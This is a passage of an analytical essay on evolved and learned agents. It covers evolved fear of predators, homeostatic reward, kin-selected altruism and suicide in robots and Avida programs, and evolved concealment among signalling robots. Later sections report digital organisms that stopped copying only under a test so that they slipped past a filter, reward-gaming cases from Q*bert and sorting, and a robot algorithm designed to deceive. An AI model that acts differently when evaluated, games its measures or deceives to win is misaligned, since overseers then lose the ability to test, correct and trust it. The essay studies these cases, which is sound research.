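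Kanagawa and Doya argue that fear of predators has to be inborn because "individuals cannot learn from death". An agent that survives a collision can learn to avoid the next one, but it can't learn from being eaten by a predator.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps each, which gave about 470 to 500 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. Food became strongly rewarding for both species. Movement became rewarding for prey, which they take as a sign that constant exploration was useful. For predators, movement became rewarding in some runs and unpleasant in others, perhaps because predators ate less often and had more need to save energy.

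In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a fear of predators. In the other two, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. Prey in those two runs were also strongly attracted to one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made individual escape less necessary. Predators in the same runs evolved almost no attraction to the sight of prey, perhaps because the prey were drawn to them.

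One of the runs that ended with fearful prey provides some support for the idea that living in groups made a liking for predators harmless. About halfway through, the prey split into two lineages. One mostly liked the sight of predators and lived in larger groups, while members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for several million steps, until the more fearful lineage overtook the other between 8 and 9 million steps. This suggests that grouping and escape were both workable strategies. It doesn't confirm the idea, because Kanagawa and Doya didn't test grouping and the liking for predators separately.

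They then varied the food supply and the width of the predators' mouths. A wider mouth lets a predator catch prey from more angles.

| Condition | Average prey | Average predators | What prey evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 349 | 23 | Fear in three of five runs |
| Small mouths | 398 | 23 | Less fear, less attraction to other prey |
| Large mouths | 331 | 22 | More fear, more attraction to other prey |
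| Less food | 375 | 19 | About as much fear, more avoidance of other prey |
| More food | 342 | 25 | Mostly attraction to predators |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 424 | None | Attraction to pitfalls, avoidance of one another |

More dangerous predators produced more fear, as expected if selection was adjusting the weight to the threat. But extra food led to more predators and less fear, so fear can't depend only on the number of predators. The results with extra food are less certain because Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a population died out. That left five of 13 runs with extra food, compared with five of six with large mouths and five of six with less food.

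The large-mouthed predators mostly evolved to find eating unpleasant. They presumably still ate enough because their wide mouths caught any prey that touched them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that less eager hunting may have kept the prey from collapsing. In the run they excluded, the predators found food and the sight of prey highly rewarding just before the prey population crashed and the predators died out. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few runs. Either way, a predator can depend entirely on food without having food as a goal.

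### Why pitfalls didn't become frightening

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it touched one, and it needed 20 to 30 to reproduce. Five of the seven runs avoided extinction, and in all five the agents evolved to find the sight of pitfalls rewarding despite this loss.

Kanagawa and Doya think the reason was food, which tended to build up around the pitfalls and made going there worthwhile despite the risk. Many agents died close to pitfalls, but some survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya add that pitfalls put less pressure on agents than predators do, because pitfalls don't hunt, usually don't kill outright and don't multiply.

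The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, because the two worlds differ in all of them. Scattering the food evenly around the pitfalls would be one way to find out. But the comparison does show that agents don't always evolve an aversion to something that harms them. If approaching a danger brings enough food to raise more offspring, selection can favour a liking for the danger, even though it gets some agents killed.

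### Rewarding internal balance

Designers can also write a reward that is closer to self-maintenance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed one to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within a narrow range.

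Their model gives each internal variable an ideal value, or setpoint. The agent's "drive" is its distance from the setpoints:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of variable i, h*ᵢ is its setpoint, and m and n are constants. If an outcome changes the internal state from H to H + K, the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple example, energy is the only variable, its setpoint is 100, and m and n both equal 1. If an agent with an energy level of 60 eats a meal worth 25 units, its drive falls from 40 to 15, so the reward is 25. If it starts at 90 and eats the same meal, it ends up at 115. Its drive rises from 10 to 15, so the reward is −5.

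Keramati and Gutkin usually make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, so that food is worth more to a hungrier agent. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the meal is worth 1,375 to an agent at 60 and 3,375 to an agent at 20. Kanagawa and Doya's prey get the same reward for a meal however much energy they have, though their networks could learn to behave differently when energy is low.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the setpoints over time, provided that it discounts future rewards, which means giving less weight to later ones. Without discounting, an agent would be indifferent between keeping its internal state steady and coming close to death, as long as it ended in the same state either way. For example, if its drive jumps from 10 to 90 and returns to 10 at the next step, the rewards are −80 and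 +80, which add up to zero, the same as if the drive had stayed at 10. If each step's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the total is −80 + 72 = −8, so the agent has a reason to avoid the jump.

These agents can learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, a signal came an hour before a dose of alcohol that lowered body temperature. The agent gradually learned to start warming up at the signal because this kept its temperature closer to the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin had chosen the goal of staying near the setpoint, but the agent learned to warm up as a means to it. Animals in experiments developed a similar response, and their temperature rose above normal when the signal came but the alcohol did not.

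Yoshida wanted a better reward for survival robots, which he traces back to Walter's tortoises. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), he argues that a badly designed reward could cause serious problems for a robot that has to learn for days or months. Yoshida and colleagues have since used homeostatic rewards to produce integrated behaviour in robots and, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, to study eating over longer periods. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers a version in which several learners each handle one need and compete to choose the next action.

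In all these agents the goal is built in and only the behaviour is learned. Kanagawa and Doya chose the four things that could affect reward in their simulation, but selection determined how much each one counted and whether it raised or lowered the reward.

### Final goals that exist because they helped

Evolved learners are easily described as trying to survive, even when they don't learn from a reward for survival. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write that each of their agents "internally optimizes for maximum expected survival", and they define its reward as a constant amount for each step it stays alive. But the learning rule they describe uses only whether the inherited evaluation has gone up or down, not that reward. An agent whose evaluation network favoured walls would therefore learn to approach them, even though collisions damage its health.

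Eating is a final goal for Kanagawa and Doya's prey. They learn to move towards food because eating is itself rewarding, not as a means to another goal. The goal of eating evolved because ancestors that had it left more offspring, but leaving offspring is not the prey's reason for eating.

Selection is likely to favour goals like these over a reward for reproduction itself because they make learning easier. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, points out that a simulated animal rewarded only for surviving offspring would have to do many unrewarded things correctly before it received anything, so it would learn slowly if at all. A reward for food comes much sooner and more often.

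One way to tell a final goal from an instrumental one is to break the link between them, for example by making food stop providing energy. A prey would still be rewarded for each item and would go on learning to eat until it starved. An agent that ate only to stay alive, and understood that food no longer helped, would stop. Kanagawa and Doya didn't try this, but the prey that liked the sight of predators come close to a natural example. In the run with large mouths that ended in the predators' extinction, the prey's average liking for predators fell suddenly. Kanagawa and Doya infer that predators had eaten many of the prey that liked them most. The population's goals changed because some of its members died, without any prey changing its own weights after discovering the danger.

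Bailey's creatures could change their goals a little faster. Each inherited a set of reward weights from its mother, along with expectations of how much reward each would bring. It then passed on a version updated by its own experience to its offspring. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarded at first, although nothing explicitly encouraged the creatures to survive. But Bailey wrote the rule that adjusted the weights, and no creature had to work out that the behaviour would kill it.

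Omohundro's chess robot would protect itself only for the sake of chess. If its goal didn't depend on which machine played, and it learned that another would play equally good chess in its place, it would lose its reason to resist being switched off. A robot that had inherited a fear of being switched off would still have that fear in the same situation.

An evolved liking for food or fear of predators shows that selection can produce agents that value food or safety for its own sake. Like foraging under implicit selection, it is not evidence for instrumental convergence, however strongly it makes an agent protect itself. People dispute whether AI systems could acquire similar drives.

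A prey that cared only about food would also have an instrumental reason to avoid predators, since being eaten would stop it from getting more food. But it would have to predict its own death to act on that reason. Kanagawa and Doya's prey each learned alone, from a random start, and none could have learned from experience what it would lose by being eaten.

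## When does selection favour giving up life or resources?

In most of the experiments so far, a robot or program that lasted longer scored more points or left more copies. But selection can also spread behaviour that kills the individual or leaves food for others. Since 1964, biologists have had a rule for predicting when this will happen.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton wanted to explain altruism, meaning behaviour that benefits others at a cost to the individual. His rule is that altruism spreads when

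rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the altruist loses, b is the number that others gain, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how genetically alike the members of a group are compared with the whole population, from 0 for a random group to 1 for clones.

A gene that kills its carrier can become more common because relatives are likely to carry it too. Suppose a program would make two more copies of itself if it lived, but its death would let its neighbours make five more between them. If r is 0.5, rb is 2.5, which is more than the two copies lost, so a gene for dying spreads. If r is 0.3, rb is 1.5 and the gene dies out.

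### Robots that could share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Eight robots had 60 seconds to push eight food items to the white wall of a small arena. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept or shared the reward for an item it had pushed there. The robot earned c points if it kept the reward; if it shared, it earned nothing and the other seven split b points equally.

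The experimenters controlled relatedness by cloning.

| Make-up of the group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight robots picked at random | 0 |
| Clones in sets of 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| Six clones and two others | 0.54 |
| Seven clones and one other | 0.75 |
| Eight clones | 1 |

In the group with seven clones, for example, each clone has six copies of itself among its seven companions, while the eighth robot has none. Averaged over all eight robots, the share of companions that are clones is 0.75. The robots had no way to recognise their clones, so they couldn't favour them.

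Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the four levels of relatedness above zero. They evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

At the start, the robots shared about half of the food they collected. Sharing became nearly universal whenever r was greater than c/b, and nearly disappeared whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed at about half, but some populations drifted towards sharing and others away from it. The rule predicts this, because selection then favours neither choice.

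The match is less surprising because the experimenters set both b and c. Their main test was whether complicated genetics would upset the rule. Hamilton's original version assumes that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently, and neither was true of these robots. In the two treatments that the researchers examined, a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than 25% in over 40% of robots, and a mutation's effect often depended on another gene. The rule still held, but the costs and benefits in this experiment simply added up, which they often don't in nature, and robots that shared lost points rather than their lives.

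Relatedness also affected helping in other robot experiments, and it affects whether robots signal honestly. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by accident, so they must have been avoiding helping.

### Programs that kill themselves

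*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested whether benefits to relatives are enough for self-killing to evolve in Avida, a system of digital organisms on a grid. Each organism had a genome of 100 instructions and placed its offspring in a neighbouring square, killing any organism already there. The experimenters added a self-killing instruction to Avida's programming language, and organisms could acquire it by mutation.

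1. When an organism runs the instruction, it has a 5% chance of dying. Otherwise nothing happens.
2. If it dies, the system compares its genome with those of all organisms within two squares. Those that differ by no more than three instructions count as relatives.
3. In one version, the offspring of relatives then get five times as much processor time. In the other, the offspring of non-relatives get a fifth as much.

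After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of organisms ran the instruction in the version that helped relatives, and 7.1% did in the version that harmed non-relatives. When death had no effect on the neighbours, the figure was 0.09%. The benefit to relatives therefore explains why the behaviour spread. It failed to evolve in some runs where death helped relatives directly, but always evolved to some extent where death harmed their competitors.

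These percentages are for attempts, and running the instruction is closer to taking a small risk of death than to choosing to die. An organism that runs it once survives 19 times out of 20, and it may benefit if a relative with the same instruction dies nearby.

The main threat to the behaviour came from cheats, organisms that counted as relatives but lacked the self-killing instruction, so they could benefit from others' deaths without taking the risk. Vostinar and colleagues varied how different two genomes could be and still count as related. When every organism counted, each death helped an average of about 18 cheats early in the run, and hardly any organisms ran the instruction by the end. When the limit was three differences, each death helped about five cheats, and the behaviour persisted. Too strict a limit meant that each death reached fewer relatives. When only exact copies counted,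 a death reached about seven relatives early in the run, compared with about 20 under the three-difference limit.

The experimenters supplied both the suicide instruction and a perfect test of kinship, so evolution determined only how often organisms used the instruction. The result shows that selection can maintain suicide in organisms that could easily have lost it, though not that selection can invent it.

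In a related Avida experiment, Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014), in *More Bang For Your Buck*, modelled bacteria that burst and release a toxin. One instruction let an organism explode, killing every non-relative in the surrounding 5 × 5 block. Another let it count nearby relatives, so it could hold back when there were few competitors to kill. Both instructions spread from an ancestor that had neither. Organisms that could count relatives killed more competitors per explosion and outcompeted those that exploded without checking. Johnson and colleagues also describe earlier work in which suicide was most likely to evolve when relatives lived close together. When the system scattered offspring at random, a death was less likely to benefit relatives.

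### Shorter lives

An organism can also benefit its relatives by dying before it has used up the local food. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, modelled this on a grid where each square is empty, holds food, or holds food and a consumer. Food spreads into neighbouring empty squares, and consumers reproduce into neighbouring squares that hold food. A consumer can die in two ways:

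- It uses up its food and leaves an empty square.
- It dies of built-in mortality, with a fixed probability per time step, and leaves the food behind.

Consumers inherit their rates of reproduction and built-in mortality, and both rates can mutate. The model allows built-in mortality to be zero, but it evolved to be above zero under every combination of food growth and consumption that Werfel and colleagues tried. In one example, consumers took an average of five steps to exhaust a square, and built-in mortality limited their lives to an average of 2.7 steps. When exhausting a square took 200 steps, the limit was 170 steps.

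Werfel and colleagues also introduced single consumers into established populations. A consumer whose descendants could evolve built-in mortality took over a population without it in 1.2% to 2.5% of trials, compared with at most 0.03% for a consumer without that ability. In several million trials, no consumer without built-in mortality took over a population that had it.

Werfel and colleagues found that this arrangement can survive mutants that don't die early, despite the standard objection that such cheats should ruin it. The mutants eat the food that others leave and have more offspring, so their genes do spread at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But offspring settle next to their parents, so the mutants' descendants end up in an area that they have stripped of food, and shorter-lived neighbours replace them.

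This answer depends on how far offspring can travel and how much food there is. When offspring could travel far enough to mix the whole population, limited lifespans did not evolve, because the descendants of cheats no longer lived with the damage. Lifespans also rose to the model's limit when food was abundant. Werfel and colleagues argue that real organisms usually have limited food and limited movement. They got similar results in many variants of the model, including one with sexual reproduction.

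Researchers disagree about whether real animals age for this reason. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, describe the mainstream view that ageing can evolve without such a benefit. Accidents, predators and disease kill many animals before they grow old, so selection does little to keep old bodies in good condition. *Directional selection coupled with kin selection favors the establishment of senescence* (2023) notes that several researchers have returned to the idea that selection favours ageing directly. Werfel and colleagues offer their mechanism as an addition to the mainstream ones. Their model is good evidence that selection doesn't always lengthen life when it can, though it is weak evidence about why people age.

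### Food left uneaten

Robots can also evolve to take less food than they could. Montanier and Bredeche studied this using mEDEA, the algorithm in which robots spread their genomes when they meet. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (2011), 100 simulated robots shared 800 food items, each holding up to 50 units of energy. A robot's network determined how much of an item the robot took, and the more it took, the longer the item needed to grow back.

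The experimenters varied the time a fully eaten food item took to regrow from 25 to 400 steps, with 600 runs for each of 16 settings. When food grew back quickly, most populations took nearly everything they could store. When regrowth took about 100 steps or more, they evolved to leave some behind.

Montanier and Bredeche then made robots favour genomes similar to their own when choosing which to adopt. This roughly doubled the amount of food left behind, as one would expect if restraint benefits relatives, but fewer robots stayed active, so restraint had gone beyond what was good for the population. Restraint also became excessive when they halved the regrowth time for populations that had evolved under scarcity. The robots became greedier for a while and more of them stayed active, but restraint then increased again and the number of active robots fell. They couldn't fully explain why the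 greedier strategy didn't last, given that it kept more robots active.

A follow-up, Montanier and Bredeche's *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (2013), compared robots that could evolve how much of each food item they left uneaten with robots that had to leave either 5 or 40 units. The robots that could evolve this amount left nothing while food was plentiful and about 5 units once it became scarce. The experimenters kept lengthening the time food took to regrow until every population died out. Populations that had to leave 5 units survived best at first, and those that had to leave 40 did better later. The populations that evolved their own amount were rarely the worst at any stage.

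Montanier and Bredeche call this restraint altruism and measure it as the energy that a robot could have stored but didn't take. That measure doesn't establish altruism, because a robot that stays in one area may return to the same item, so leaving some food may partly benefit the robot itself.

### Dying for points

The behaviours above became common because they helped genes spread. By contrast, an evolved player of the video game Q*bert died repeatedly because it scored more points that way.

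In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered versions of a network, let each play, and averaged the best 50 to produce the next network. It ranked them only by game score. A game included several lives, and the experimenters let it continue after the first death to allow strategies that spanned more than one life.

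In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies chase it. One evolved player collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win an extra one, so the player could keep repeating the jump.

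The game did count these deaths, but the player could replace the lives it lost, so it did not need to avoid losing them. This resembles Bostrom's exception for programs that can copy themselves. The player still needed to stay in the game, and its strategy achieved that.

Evolved players failed more plainly at self-preservation in another game, Seaquest. In most runs, the player steered its submarine to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and soon died because it didn't respond to running out of oxygen. Living longer would have given it more time to score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think evolution got stuck because this strategy was easy to find and much better than playing at random. The Lausanne robots had similar trouble with obstacles.

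### Is sacrifice just another means?

Selection preserves whatever gets copied, which may not be the individual. When an organism in Avida kills itself, copies of the instruction that killed it survive in its relatives. A score can also favour death if dying gains more points than it loses.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that sacrifice is a means to an end. Their thesis doesn't imply that agents will stay in operation when dying would serve their goals better. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022) similarly describes programmed death as a loss at a lower level, such as the cell, that brings a gain at a higher one, such as the organism.

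I think this reply is mostly right. Resources still mattered in these experiments when individuals gave up life or food. Organisms in Avida died in ways that gave their relatives more processor time or left their competitors with less, and robots that left food uneaten made more of it available later. Most of the cases also involve selection for reproduction. If that is a reason not to count foraging as evidence for instrumental convergence, it is also a reason not to count suicide as evidence against it.

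But this reply means that an agent's having a goal isn't enough to predict that it will protect itself. We also need to know what its death would achieve, and whether anything else would keep pursuing the goal afterwards. Whether selection favoured sacrifice depended on how many neighbours were relatives in Avida, and on how many points the agent got for killing an enemy in Q*bert. If the thesis counts both survival and sacrifice as means to a goal, it can predict survival only where there is reason to think sacrifice would achieve less.

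## Did evolved robots and programs deceive?

In the food-sharing experiment, robots gave food away when enough of their companions were clones. A few years earlier, some of the same researchers gave robots a light that could show others where food was. Clones used the light to help one another. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, the lights made their colonies worse at feeding. Magazines reported that the robots had learned to lie. Whether the robots deceived one another depends on how the lights affected other robots and on what counts as deception.

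### Two meanings of deception

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, discuss a definition from game theory in which a deceiver chooses its actions to manipulate someone else's beliefs. Such a deceiver needs some representation of what the other agent believes and what would change that belief. Wagner and Arkin prefer a broader definition from the psychologists Bond and Robinson, who count any false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Their example is a grasshopper coloured like rock and moss. A predator overlooks it and moves on, and the grasshopper needn't know anything about predators for this to happen.

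Deception in the broader sense, called functional deception, is signalling that misleads a receiver to the sender's benefit, whether or not the sender has beliefs or intentions. A robot with a few dozen connections could deceive in this sense, but it could hardly represent another robot's beliefs.

Sara Mitri, who worked on the robots with lights, gives a stricter test in her thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009). She calls a signal deceptive if receivers end up worse off than if they hadn't perceived it. Great tits meet this test when they give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from crowded food. So do ravens that lead others to search empty food stores. A bird that finds food and keeps quiet withholds information but doesn't deceive anyone in this sense.

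### Robots with a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with one food source and one poison source. Both sources gave off the same red light, which was visible from anywhere in the arena. The robots could tell them apart only at close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

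Every robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light didn't add or subtract points. But only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

The controller's 30 connections linked ten inputs directly to three outputs. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third turned the light on or off. The robot's only memory was a trace of having touched food or poison, which faded to half strength in under a second.

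The experimenters varied whether each colony had ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether the computer copied the best fifth of individual robots or all the robots from the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with the lights enabled and 20 times with them disabled. Each run lasted 500 generations, with 100 colonies.

| Colony members | Which robots the computer copied | Where robots tended to light up | Colony performance compared with no lights |
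|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Those in the best colonies | Near the food (12 runs) or near the poison (8 runs) | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Those in the best colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Far from the food | Worse |

According to Mitri's thesis, lights improved performance by 7% to 17% in three of the four combinations and reduced it by 4.7% in the fourth.

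When the robots in a colony were clones and selection acted on whole colonies, the robots' response to light matched how they used it. They approached blue light in all 12 runs where they lit up near the food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where they lit up near the poison. Hamilton's rule roughly predicts such helpful signals among clones.

In all 20 runs, the unrelated robots that competed as individuals lit up mainly when they were far from the food. In 17 of those runs, other robots still tended to approach the light, although one would expect them to have evolved to ignore or avoid it.

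Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction to blue light evolved early in the runs. The first robots switched their lights on and off at random. Once robots became good at finding food, they gathered around it, so blue light was most concentrated there, and robots that approached it found food sooner. On this account, lighting up away from the food evolved later, as a "deceptive strategy" that exploited the attraction and reduced competition for food. The attraction did weaken during the last 200 generations, as it should if following the light had become less useful.

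### How the robots came to hide food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In one set of runs, they forced every robot to light up at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was always significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the light attracted robots.

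The light was a cue, meaning information that an animal or robot gives away as a by-product of what it is doing. Biologists reserve the word "signal" for a trait that selection has shaped because of its effect on what others learn, and nothing in these runs had shaped the lights to convey information.

To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's all-round view into quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. Their index was

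I = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of those four frequencies, and H_max is its value when all four are equal. The index is 0 if blue light gives no clue to where the food is, and 1 if the food always lies in the same place in the ranking.

In another set of runs, the robots' use of the light could evolve. They again began by lighting up about half the time wherever they were, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The index would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. Even this modest clue drew competitors to the food, so robots that kept their lights off there did better. The index then fell steeply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

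Some robots still lit up near the food, however. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light. On a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always approaching), their attraction averaged 0.06, compared with 0.20 when lighting was random.

Mitri and colleagues explain this as selection weakening its own effect. A robot that lights up beside the food is worse off only if others come. As more robots stayed dark there, the light became a less reliable sign of food and robots responded to it less, so the few that still lit up lost less by doing so. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection was now too weak to remove them all.

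The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not strong. If it is correct, selection against lighting up near food should have been stronger when robots were more attracted to light. The two were significantly correlated in only 11 of the 20 runs, and the average correlation was weak, at 0.13.

The researchers also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its normal value from generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but their light still revealed about as much about the food's location. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, so more of them could light up near it.

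### Withholding information or giving false information

A robot that keeps its light off at the food withholds information, while one that lights up elsewhere may draw others to a place with no food if the population tends to approach blue light. The 2007 paper describes the robots' behaviour mainly as giving false information, while the 2009 paper describes it as suppressing information. Mitri writes in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information.

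The later interpretation fits the results better. All the robots started out lighting up half the time, so if the only change was that they lit up less near food, they would end up lighting up mostly away from it, even without selection for luring others. The 2009 paper reports that lighting fell most near the food, not that it rose elsewhere. A robot far from the food also seems to gain little by attracting others, while one already feeding gains immediately by staying dark.

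Some evidence does suggest deception. The colonies did worse with lights than without, which is the comparison Mitri's own test for deception uses. She attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to light, which scored close to zero. The rest did about equally well whether light slightly attracted or slightly repelled them. But if all the others had matched her best average of 0.29, the low scores of that 2.3% would have reduced the overall average by only about 2%, so they may not explain the whole loss. Lights away from the food may have misled some robots, even if selection didn't favour such lights for that reason.

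The robots' score counted only time spent at the food and the poison, so no robot gained or lost points for its light. Staying dark spread because it left more room at the food. Something close to deception therefore evolved as a means to a higher score, though it was not itself scored.

Concealment arose only under some conditions, though, and individual robots were scored the same way in all four combinations, so knowing what a robot is scored on isn't enough to predict whether it will conceal anything. In a further experiment, Mitri used groups of eight with the same five levels of relatedness as in the food-sharing study. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated food and the better they performed. When she made the robots unable to see blue light, performance no longer varied significantly with relatedness, which is good evidence that relatedness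 affected performance through the lights.

### How the story changed in retelling

Popular accounts made the robots sound more cunning than they were. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) correctly reports that the robots lit up far from the food, but describes members of a clan leading strangers astray. The colonies where this happened had no clans, because all ten robots were unrelated. Abrams writes in *Discover* magazine's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* that "cheater" robots lit up to tell others that the poison was food. Yong (2009) is headlined *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, although the study it reports is about suppressing information.

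The poison version also appears in Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, which says that competing robots "evolved to signal blue at poison". Mitri and Keller are among the collection's many co-authors. The 2007 paper says only that the robots lit up "far away from the food".

The robots lit up less often near the food than near the poison or in the rest of the arena. The poison version therefore has some basis, but the robots weren't singling out the poison. Because a robot's light is on its own body, the robot would have to go to the poison to mark it, and would risk losing points.

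Lehman and colleagues add a detail that isn't in the papers. In some runs, robots that had found food still lit up, but drove behind the food, where others couldn't see them. Lehman and colleagues cite a personal communication for this and don't report how often it happened. If the account is right, driving behind the food was another way of withholding information.

### Programs that stopped copying when tested

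A stranger case in the same collection comes from Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments on suicide. Avida's organisms can run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster, if they perform certain calculations on numbers they receive as input. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without faster copying getting in the way. He therefore tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying:

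1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant went back into the population.

Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria intended, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved not to copy at all when they received those inputs, but in the main population they copied faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator.

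This needs no intent, and it follows from the rule. In the illustration below, the original parent's copying rate is 1 in both places.

| Organism | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies faster everywhere | 1.5 | 1.5 | Deleted |
| Stops copying when it gets the test inputs | 0 | 1 | Passes, with no advantage yet |
| Descendant of that organism that copies faster | 0 | 1.5 | Passes and spreads |
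| Never copies | 0 | 0 | Passes but leaves no offspring |

Because the rule deleted every improvement that showed up in the test, only improvements that didn't show up could spread. An organism that stopped copying itself when it received the test inputs gained nothing at first, but its descendants could then become faster without the system detecting it. Ofria doesn't say whether the mutations came in this order, but they could have. To respond differently to the test, an organism needs only code that runs differently when it receives particular numbers.

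Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and could then copy faster in the population. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so passing once by chance was enough until the next mutation.

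His final repair worked. As the system ran, it tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because the system no longer relied on a separate test, an organism couldn't avoid removal by behaving differently during one.

This fits the functional definition of deception if the test program counts as a receiver and a low copying rate as a signal. The low rate misled the program, and the organism stayed alive. But selection favoured this behaviour directly, because organisms had to pass the test to stay in the population. The robots' dark lights, by contrast, evolved as a means to an unrelated score.

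The Avida case also differs from most of the other cases in the collection where evolution exploited a flaw in a measurement. In one, an evolutionary algorithm that had to repair a faulty sorting program produced a program that always returned an empty list. It passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order, and it would have returned an empty list outside the tests too. The Avida organisms behaved differently when the system measured them, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the difference.

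### What the collection can support

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, which makes them good evidence that such things can happen. Many would otherwise have been lost, because researchers usually treat a result like Ofria's as a bug, fix it and leave it out of the paper.

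The collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. Researchers submitted stories because they were surprising, and the editors then chose among them. Nobody submitted a case in which a filter worked as planned, and the account of Ofria's experiment doesn't include the number of populations that evolved to stop copying in the test. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how common these surprises are.

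Some details also need checking against the original papers, as with the robots and the poison. Another example is the evolved Q*bert player. According to the collection, the game didn't count the player's jumps as lost lives, but the original paper reports that it did. The difference matters because the player gives up nothing if its deaths don't count.

### Robots programmed to deceive

Wagner and Arkin built deception into their robots. In their main example, a robot hides in one of three corridors, and another robot can search only one of them. The hider can leave false tracks, a sound or a source of heat in a corridor it isn't using. Its program works roughly as follows.

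1. It checks whether deception is worthwhile. The hider's outcome must depend heavily on what the seeker does, and their interests must conflict.
2. It works out which false picture of the situation would lead the seeker to choose wrongly.
3. It predicts how each available false signal would change the seeker's view.
4. It sends the signal that comes closest to producing the false picture, and then hides.

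In one worked example, the hider estimates a 93% chance that the seeker will believe the hider is in the right-hand corridor if tracks, sound and heat all point there. The hider uses a model of the seeker to make this estimate, because false heat would not fool a seeker without an infrared sensor.

Wagner and Arkin also tested the first step on 1,000 random situations, without simulating any robots. Their program classified 191 of them as calling for deception, and an agent that deceived in those did significantly better overall than one that never deceived. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had the other agent act on the false picture either always or 80% of the time. The test didn't examine whether a robot could make another agent believe it.

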